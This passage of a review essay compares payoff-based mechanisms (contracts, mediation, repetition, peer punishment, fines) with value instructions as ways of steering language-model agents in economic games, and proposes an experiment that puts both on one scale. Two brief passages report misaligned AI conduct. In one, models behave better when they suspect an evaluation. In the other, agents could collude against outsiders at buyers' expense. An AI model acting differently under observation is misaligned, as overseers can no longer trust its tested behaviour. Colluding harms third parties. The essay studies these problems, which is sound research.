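| **Defect, with contract** | 1.5 | 1 |

Without the contract, a player earns 1 point more by defecting, whatever its partner does. Under the contract, it earns half a point more by cooperating, again whatever its partner does, so a selfish player should cooperate. Any payment above 1 point has this effect. The contract adds no points, since the two players still earn 3 in total when only one defects. Both have a reason to sign, because they can expect 2 points each with the contract and 1 without it.

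A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the partner does not delegate, the mediator defects for the player, who earns the same as by defecting directly. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when the partner also delegates.

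In the repeated game, the incentive comes from later rounds. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Let δ be the chance of another round after each one. A player who always cooperates can expect to earn

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

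The first total is at least as large as the second when δ is at least 1/2. The experiment used a δ of 0.8, which makes cooperating worth 10 points and defecting 7. The agents could see only three past rounds, but that is enough for the threat to deter defection, because defecting gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point in each of the next three rounds, for an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points.

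Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can make full cooperation an equilibrium. Repetition and reputation do so only if another round is likely enough. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, because agents can ignore one another's records or refuse to sign a contract. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether selfish agents cooperate under these rules.

### Which rules worked

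The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. A score of 0% means they earned as much as if everyone had defected, and 100% as much as if everyone had cooperated. The last column shows the score after selection, a simulation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | All four games | After selection |
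|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediation worked best overall. In the trust game, the two players earn 20 points between them whenever the first invests, even if the second keeps everything, so a group in which nobody shared could still score 100%. Leaving out this game lowers the score for repetition to 49% and for reputation to 21%, but doesn't change the ranking of the mechanisms.

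The strength of the incentive does not explain the differences between games. By the calculation above, the threshold for the chance of another round is 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and only 1/4 in the traveler's dilemma. The actual chance was well above both thresholds. Yet compared with the prisoner's dilemma, the agents achieved less than half as much of the gain in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of those two games, when they had nothing to retaliate against. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the prisoner's dilemma may be easier because it is simpler and more common in training data. Also, in a group of three, a single defector can end cooperation for everyone.

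Reputation did worst because the agents did not reward good records. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. Fuller records made the results worse, although the proof for reputation relies on them to distinguish justified defections from unjustified ones. The agents mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in their written reasoning for 58% of decisions under reputation, more than under any other mechanism.

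Contracts and mediation require less of each agent, because one well-written proposal is enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as profitable as defecting whatever the others did, so agents faced a simple decision once a contract was in force. Mediation came second largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning plan made delegating worthwhile.

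A contract can also transfer money unfairly between agents. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that each player earns when all cooperate. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. These averages varied a lot between repetitions, but they show that a high group score can hide a poor result for one member.

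### Why selection helped

In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, where users copied whoever earned more, selfish instructions spread through large groups and welfare collapsed. Selection also reduced the agents' gain in the unmodified games here, from 7% to 2%, but raised it to almost 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts. Agents that cooperated under these rules earned more as they met more agents like themselves, while GPT-4o and other unreliable partners became rare.

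However, selection could only choose among six existing models, so it could not produce a new agent that had learned to write misleading contracts or exploit a mediator's plan. The near-perfect scores therefore show only that cooperation withstood competition from these six models.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that the rules worked through self-interest. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons behind each decision, and the most common under every mechanism were the agent's own payoff and the strategic equilibrium. Without the mechanism, the same reasons would lead the agents to defect.

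The mechanisms would work equally well for agents that cooperate against outsiders, a risk Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. In the Cournot market, an enforceable contract to stay out of each other's product market would have protected the two firms' profits at buyers' expense. The benchmark also assumes that payments go through and that mediators follow their published plans, so somebody still has to build and maintain a system that agents can trust.

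### Peer punishment

Mediators and contracts are enforced automatically in these games, at no cost to the players, but when agents have to punish one another, the punisher pays. In a standard version of the public goods game, four players receive 20 tokens each round, and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player. After seeing the contributions, a player can spend 1 token to remove 3 from someone else. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, this option raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15.

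A player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20, and four punishment points cancel that gain. But a selfish player would rather let someone else pay for those points. Spending a token on punishment pays off only if it raises later contributions by at least 2.5 tokens, since the punisher gets back 0.4 of each. It can't pay off in the last round because there are no later contributions. If all the players are selfish and know when the game ends, the option to punish should therefore not change how they play.

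Consistent with this prediction, *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports that agents told to maximise their final earnings contributed almost nothing in a game of up to ten rounds, even though they could punish one another. Whether peer punishment works thus seems to depend on what the agents value in a way that a binding contract does not.

Among agents without such an instruction, the option to punish could even reduce cooperation. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that final-round contributions were lower with this option at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. In three of the models, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish others, so this was not revenge. The largest model did direct its punishment at low contributors, but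 its contributions still fell slightly.

To test whether the word "punishment" caused the drop, Teo gave the same sanction four names without changing its cost or effect. The table shows final-round contributions in tokens. The main comparison appears to have used the word "deduction", since its results match that column exactly.

| Model size | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
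|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

In three of the four models, the harshest label, "punishment", produced the highest contributions, which rules out a simple aversion to harsh words. Teo concludes that the sanction's cost, not its name, lowered cooperation. But the test never varied the cost, and the name mattered a good deal. In the 14B model, contributions differed by almost 5 tokens between "points" and "punishment", more than twice the drop in the main comparison. In the 7B model, contributions under the "fee" label ended slightly above those in the game without sanctions.

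The program also recorded no punishment when it could not parse an agent's reply, so sanctions may have been weaker than the agents intended.

Bin Tareaf ran the same game with other small models and found that the punishment option lowered final contributions in four of the nine that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, and did not change in two models that never punished. Falling contributions may also have provoked more punishment, so this correlation does not show that punishment caused the decline.

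These models also had less room to raise their contributions than people do. People's contributions usually decline without punishment, whereas seven of the eleven models for which Bin Tareaf had complete data contributed more at the end than at the start. Four of the eleven ended at 97% or more of their endowment, so punishment could barely raise their contributions but could still lower them or waste tokens. Teo's 7B model already contributed 15.56 of its 20 tokens, so it could not have matched the 12-token gain seen in people.

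Punishment can help when contributions would otherwise collapse. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams whose members shared one reward, and tested it at ten points during training. Without punishment, average contributions to a public good varied between 31% and 81% of the endowment. In the last quarter of training, 71% of runs had a final round in which nobody contributed. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

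In an example run from *Bias Cascade* (2026), contributions fell from 46% to zero over five rounds without punishment. With punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, even though the agents stopped punishing after the start. One run is weak evidence, but it shows how the gains from punishment could cover what agents spend on it, since they rarely have to punish if the threat is enough to keep contributions up.

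Zarov and colleagues also found that training for a shared reward did not make cooperation reliable in games without enforcement. In a stag hunt, eight agents could each take a guaranteed 4 tokens or try for a larger reward that required at least six of them to take part. The share trying for the larger reward fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they gave openly selfish reasons no more often than before.

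In another test, a crew with limited air could draw lots to decide who would leave and die so that the others could live, but nothing forced those drawn to go. In 2 of 30 runs at the last stage of training, most of those drawn refused, nobody else volunteered, and everyone on board ran out of air. Agreeing on a procedure was not enough without a way to enforce it.

### Trading rules with the same preferences

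Contracts and punishments change what an agent earns for cooperating. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) instead varied who could trade with whom, in what order and through what kind of offer. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent could trade once per period. The models, values, costs and instructions about payoffs stayed the same under every set of rules.

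If the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, the total gain is 260 − 140, or 120 per period. Chupilkin measured efficiency as the share of this gain that the agents achieved. In a call market, all agents submit sealed offers and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers choose among them. In a posted-bid market, buyers name prices and sellers choose. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive in random order and either accept a standing offer or make their own. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades if its two proposals overlap.

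| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Posted-offer market | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Posted-bid market | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

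Average efficiency ranged from 56.4% to 88.6%, a difference of 32 points without any change in what the agents wanted. Part of this gap comes from the random pairing in bilateral bargaining, which sometimes matches a buyer with a seller whose cost is too high, or a low-cost seller with a buyer who values the good less than others do. Even if every agent offered its true value or cost, bilateral bargaining would achieve only about 84% of the possible gain on average. Gemini came close to that limit, so its lower score there than in the call market is weak evidence that it bargained badly. The other three models fell well short of the limit.

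The rules also determined who benefited more. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers named the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers named them. In both cases, the agents who set prices gave away most of the gains, although their payoffs depended on keeping them.

This experiment measured gains from trade, not cooperation in a social dilemma, because a buyer and seller who trade at an agreed price both profit immediately. It also did not hold every incentive constant, since the trading rules determine what a given bid can earn. But it shows that agents with the same preferences can achieve very different results depending on how much the rules require them to work out. A call market matches buyers with sellers, so each agent only has to make a reasonable offer, whereas an agent in a double auction must also decide whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one. Gemini was the most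 efficient of the four models in the call market and the least efficient in the double auction.

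## Can the size of the two effects be compared fairly?

In the Cournot market, enforced penalties worked better than a written ban, while in the policy games, personas kept groups from following their payoffs. Neither result shows which kind of influence is stronger in general, because nobody matched the sizes of the payoff and instruction changes. A fair comparison would vary the strength of both and find how large a payoff change has the same effect as a given instruction. A few recent experiments come close.

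### Unequal doses

A one-line persona and a fine that takes a firm's entire profit are not equally strong interventions. If the fine has the larger effect, a stronger text or a smaller fine might have reversed the result. Among Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing agents, Gemini 3 Flash mostly broke the rule under a small, unlikely fine but always followed it under a larger, likelier one. A researcher who tested only one of these fines would have drawn the wrong conclusion about fines in general.

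Testing several levels does not remove the problem. In the bargaining game of Zaman and colleagues, changing the penalty by one level had about twice the effect of changing the framing by one level, but the researchers chose how far apart the levels were. If the penalties had been a tenth as large, changing them by one level would probably have had a much smaller effect on the same agents.

### When neither change works alone

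Even with fixed doses, there may be no separate effects to compare. Suppose an experiment tests two changes, A and B, and measures how often agents reach some outcome:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 0% | 0% |
| **With A** | 0% | 90% |

A raises the rate by 0 points without B and by 90 points with B, so its average effect is (0 + 90)/2, or 45 points. B's average effect is also 45 points, and the interaction is 90 − 0, or 90 points. Neither change has any effect alone, so it would be misleading to read the averages as each change producing half of the increase. The whole increase seems to come from whichever change a researcher introduces second.

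These figures come from Qwen2.5-32B in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's tragedy-favouring scenarios. One change was to show the payoff table, and the other was to replace the persona with an instruction to act on the payoffs.

The size of an interaction also depends on what the researchers measure. An equilibrium in those games requires all four agents to make the right choice. Suppose each agent makes it 10% of the time with neither change, 53% with change A, 54% with change B and 97% with both. The effects add up, so there is no interaction at the level of individual agents. But if the agents choose independently, all four get it right in about 0%, 8%, 9% and 89% of runs, which looks like a large interaction.

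### Putting both effects on one scale

One common scale is the share of variance in behaviour that each factor accounts for, which depends on the range of conditions tested. In another invented example, cooperation rises by 10 points for each extra unit of fine and by 20 points when the prompt contains a prosocial instruction. If the experiment compares fines of 0 and 2, both factors make a difference of 20 points and each accounts for half of the variance between conditions. If it compares fines of 0 and 6, the fine makes a difference of 60 points and accounts for 90%. The small shares that Backmann and colleagues found for the survival threshold in MoralSim also depend on the range of conditions tested.

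Standardised differences such as Cohen's d put outcomes on a common scale, but not the changes that caused them. The d of 1.28 for the regulator in the Cournot market still describes one particular set of fines. Cohen's d is also undefined when a model behaves identically in every run, because the standard deviation it divides by is zero. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, for example, Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half of its endowment in every baseline run of the public goods game.

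A third option is to express the instruction in units of payoff. The researcher gradually raises the gain from defecting and finds the switching point, where an agent with a given instruction cooperates half the time. The following figures are invented:

| Gain from defecting (points) | Cooperation, no instruction | Cooperation, told to serve the group | Effect of instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
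| 0 | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 49 |
| 4 | 20% | 95% | 75 |
| 6 | 5% | 80% | 75 |
| 8 | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 10 | 0% | 20% | 20 |

The agent switches at a gain of 2 without the instruction and at 8 with it, so the instruction has the same effect as a fine of 6 points for defecting. When the gain is 8, for example, the fine would cut it to 2, and an agent without the instruction would then cooperate 50% of the time, as it would with the instruction and no fine. The instruction's effect on the cooperation rate varies from 20 to 75 percentage points, but the equivalent fine is always 6 points.

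*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) includes a demonstration with scripted players instead of language models. Each player can pay for a query that helps its team. A self-interested script pays when the query costs 0.10 but not when it costs 0.20, while a script that maximises the team's total reward still pays at 0.20 and stops by 0.35. The two scripts therefore behave identically at 0.10 and 0.35 but differ completely at 0.20. An experiment with a single price could find either no effect of values or the largest possible one, depending on the price.

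### When an agent has no usable price

Economists use a similar method to estimate what people would pay for a product's features. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, applied it to language models that chose between hotel rooms for a user. Each model made 240 choices between rooms that differed in price, view and other features. The researchers then estimated the value of a feature as

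value = b(feature) / b(price),

where b(feature) measures how strongly the feature attracts the model and b(price) how strongly each extra Hong Kong dollar deters it. In some conditions, the prompt described the user as a business traveller whose company paid for everything, or as a student on a tight budget. The table shows the estimated value of access to the hotel's club, in Hong Kong dollars.

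| Model | No description | Business traveller | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 12,730 | 160 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | 9,746 | −190 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | 92,562 | No estimate |

The descriptions moved the implied prices in the expected direction, but the extreme figures are not meaningful. Rooms cost between 1,600 and 3,200 dollars, so no choice involved a price difference of more than 1,600. Gemini's figure of 92,562 arose because it almost ignored price when the company was paying, which made b(price) tiny and the ratio huge. For the student, Gemini always took the cheapest room, so no feature had a measurable value. If an instruction is strong enough, the experiment needs a much wider range of prices to find a switching point.

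Prices also depend on wording. When the researchers shortened the club's description, its value to Llama fell from $1,874 to $864. Several smaller models gave no sensible prices, because they tended to pick whichever room came first or seemed to prefer paying more.

Bin Tareaf found similar failures when he paid agents 40 points for rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game. One model switched at the right place, two moved their threshold only part of the way there, and two lowered it even though rejecting offers now paid more. The other three had no clear threshold. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40, so an exchange rate between instructions and payoffs has no meaning for such a model.

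### The price of sparing an animal

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of a value in units of fuel, in a richer setting. A model drives two tractors that bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it with no penalty, swerve around it, which usually takes 2 units of fuel, or take a long detour. Hitting a rock uses up 10 units of fuel and damages the tractor. All nine models avoided at least 99% of rocks, so their choices took the penalties into account.

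One version of the prompt listed two scoring criteria for the team, crops delivered and teamwork. The other added a third, whether the agent behaved morally, without defining "moral". Neither gave any instructions about animals. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal. For the last column, the researchers kept the morality criterion but removed a short section of driving instructions that did not mention animals.

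| Model | No morality criterion | Morality criterion | Morality criterion, shorter driving instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 4.5% | 0.9–1.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.0% | 5.4% | 2.8–4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No comparable run | 17.8% | 2.8–3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 38.7% | 3.6–4.2% |
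| Mistral Small 3.2 | 92.2% | 88.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.2–99.4% |

The researchers also raised the amount of fuel that swerving takes from 1 to 8 units. Claude Sonnet 5 responded most clearly, hitting 17% of animals when swerving took 1 unit and 38.7% when it took 8. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose by about 4 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini's did not change noticeably. Sonnet still spared most animals at 8 units, so the amount at which it would switch to hitting most of them lies above the tested range. The researchers stopped at 8 because hitting a rock takes 10 units, and if swerving took more fuel, a model could sensibly choose to hit the rock.

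The morality criterion changed behaviour by more than 80 points in five models, far more than an eightfold increase in the fuel used to swerve did in any of the three models just described. But the extra fuel use was a weak deterrent, because the tractors started with more than enough fuel for the whole harvest and never ran out, and the score depended on crops instead of fuel. Making each swerve reduce the harvest would have been a better test, and Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that future work should link fuel use more closely to the harvest.

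The morality criterion was not purely an instruction about values either, because it told the agents that morality would affect their score. Without it, DeepSeek reasoned in the one-pig case that "there's no downside to driving over the pig", so the criterion may have worked partly as a stated payoff.

The comparison also depends on how price sensitivity is measured. For Terra, a 1% higher price raised the share of animals killed by an estimated 1% or more, but lowered the share spared by only 0.026%. Both figures describe the same behaviour, and the first is larger because Terra killed so few animals to begin with.

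### What could distort the comparison

Agents may reproduce a familiar game from their training data instead of responding to the payoffs in the prompt. Bin Tareaf tested this with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs were changed so that cooperating always earned more. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were playing the standard game, where players have the most reason to defect in the last round. A model's ability to name a game when asked did not predict its behaviour, so asking models to name the game is not enough to identify the affected ones.

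A payoff effect found with one description of a game may also fail to carry over to another. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 versions of each of seven games, all with the same payoff rules. They fitted a formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs in some versions, then compared it with a formula fitted directly to a new version. On their scale, 0 means that the two formulas give the same pattern of predictions and choices, and 1 means that the patterns do not overlap. The average was 0.052 for choices between lotteries, but the social games used to study cooperation were among the least consistent, with averages of 0.464 for public goods games and 0.525 for trust games. The scale measures how often predictions differ, not by how much, so 0.464 does not mean that contributions changed by 46%.

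Bin Tareaf found that changing how information was presented significantly changed behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing its content did so in 56 of 111. But swapping the order of the two options, a change in presentation, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, which could exaggerate the effect of a moral instruction. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that the harvest was an evaluation, the share of animals it drove over fell from 19.0% to 10.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 7.5% to 5.8%, which could be due to chance. Both rates fell below 1% when the prompt included the treatment of animals in the score, which suggests that the models had not simply guessed what the researchers were measuring. Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether their models recognised a test.

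Many runs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A driver that spares an animal often meets it again, and such repeats made up 70% of Terra's 712 encounters. Brazilek and colleagues therefore counted each shift, not each encounter, as one observation. Zaman and colleagues found a pattern in 35 of 36 combinations of model and task, but these came from only six tasks. After they allowed for this, the difference between the two types of task could be due to chance (p = 0.106). Similarly, thousands of runs of one model can measure its behavior precisely but are evidence only about that model.

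Averages across models can hide opposite responses. When Han and colleagues rescaled the penalties, models' behavior shifted in different directions. When Bin Tareaf made it more profitable to reject an offer, some models raised the lowest offer they accepted, while two lowered it. If a payoff change raises cooperation by 40 points in one model and lowers it by 40 in another, the average effect is zero, although both models reacted strongly.

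Results from small or old models may not apply to current ones. The morality criterion had almost no effect on the two HarvestBench models without a reasoning mode. It also lost most of its effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 when the researchers turned reasoning off, and the share of animals killed rose from 4.5% to 94.3%. Experiments on small models could therefore underestimate what an instruction can do. All of Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and he warns that his results do not establish how frontier models behave.

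### Do games predict behaviour in other tasks?

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models in six economic games. They then had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports, with all teams drawing on one budget. Another model rated the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

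Behaviour in the games predicted some results, even after the researchers controlled for model size and general ability. In one game, agents could take tokens from a shared pool to improve their own group's work, which left fewer for the other group. Models that took one standard deviation more wrote reports that scored 0.023 lower for accuracy, 0.162 lower for quality and 0.232 lower for completeness.

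The results from other games were mixed. Models that made more effort in a coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Taking more from a common pool predicted much higher quality (+0.651) when agents could not punish one another, but much lower quality (−0.520) when they could. These two games are so similar that models probably behaved alike in both, and in that case a regression can produce large, opposite effects that mean little on their own.

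The game scores vary only between models, so Kumar and colleagues treat the results as predictions, not as evidence that cooperativeness improves reports. They also tested one change within models, a prompt to think about what others believe and intend. The prompt made play in the games more cooperative, but in the science tasks it improved only completeness, by 0.023. An instruction that changes behavior in a game may therefore have little effect in other tasks.

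Two other studies give reason for caution. Zaman and colleagues ranked their six models by how much each manipulated others, and the rankings in different tasks were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presented the same value conflicts to four models as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with software tools. The models favoured different values in the two formats. Their values also shifted with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

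### An experiment that would compare the two

A fairer test could use the four-player public goods game in which contributed tokens double and are worth half a token each to the giver. Each agent contributes all 20 tokens or none, in a single round, so that it cannot cooperate merely to earn more later. The experimenter fines or rewards agents for each token they withhold:

| Fine or bonus per withheld token | Giver's net cost per contributed token |
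|---|---|
| Fine of 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Fine of 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.50 |
| Bonus of 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Bonus of 0.75 | 1.25 |

With the largest fine, even a selfish agent should contribute, so this condition checks whether agents understand the payoffs. With the largest bonus, contributing costs the agent a lot but still raises the group's total earnings. If some agents never switch within this range, the experimenter can extend it, although with a bonus above 1, contributing would lower the group's total earnings.

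Five instructions would range from a strong aim to maximise one's own payoff, through a neutral sentence, to a strong aim to benefit the group. They could follow the format of the prompts in Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), *Teaching Values to Machines*, which begin "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" (or another value) and then briefly describe that value. Yehudai and colleagues tested these prompts on questionnaires, so a pilot study would need to test their effect in games.

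Every prompt would contain one sentence about the fine or bonus and one about the agent's aim. The two sentences would be similar in length and always appear in the same positions. When there is no fine or bonus, the prompt would state an amount of zero rather than omit the sentence. No other text would tell the agent to maximise its payoff. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a way to separate wording from substance by writing five paraphrases of a scenario at each of five levels of one quantity, such as the price of an unnecessary product. The same method here would show whether a model reacts more to the size of the fine than to the wording.

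Five payoffs, five instructions, five paraphrases and both orders of the two options make 250 prompts. With 20 replies to each, the experiment needs 5,000 decisions per model, or 40,000 for eight current models from at least four developers. The researchers would estimate a switching point for each model under each instruction and publish every model's results separately, including those of models that never switch. If a prosocial instruction raised a model's switching point from a cost of 0.25 to 0.85 per token, the instruction would have the same effect on that model as a fine of 0.60 per withheld token.

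A single round tests only how agents respond to stated payoffs, so a second stage could run for ten rounds and compare four conditions, in which a fine is announced and enforced, only announced, only enforced, or absent. This would separate the effect of losing tokens from the effect of reading about a fine, which the Cournot experiment could not do.

Finally, the same models could do a longer task, such as the data analysis in Kumar and colleagues' study, and choose between spending a budget on their own work and sharing it. The researchers would set the costs in the same proportions as in the game and predict the results before running the task. If an instruction and a fine that were equally effective in the game had very different effects in the task, the exchange rate between them would apply only to the game.
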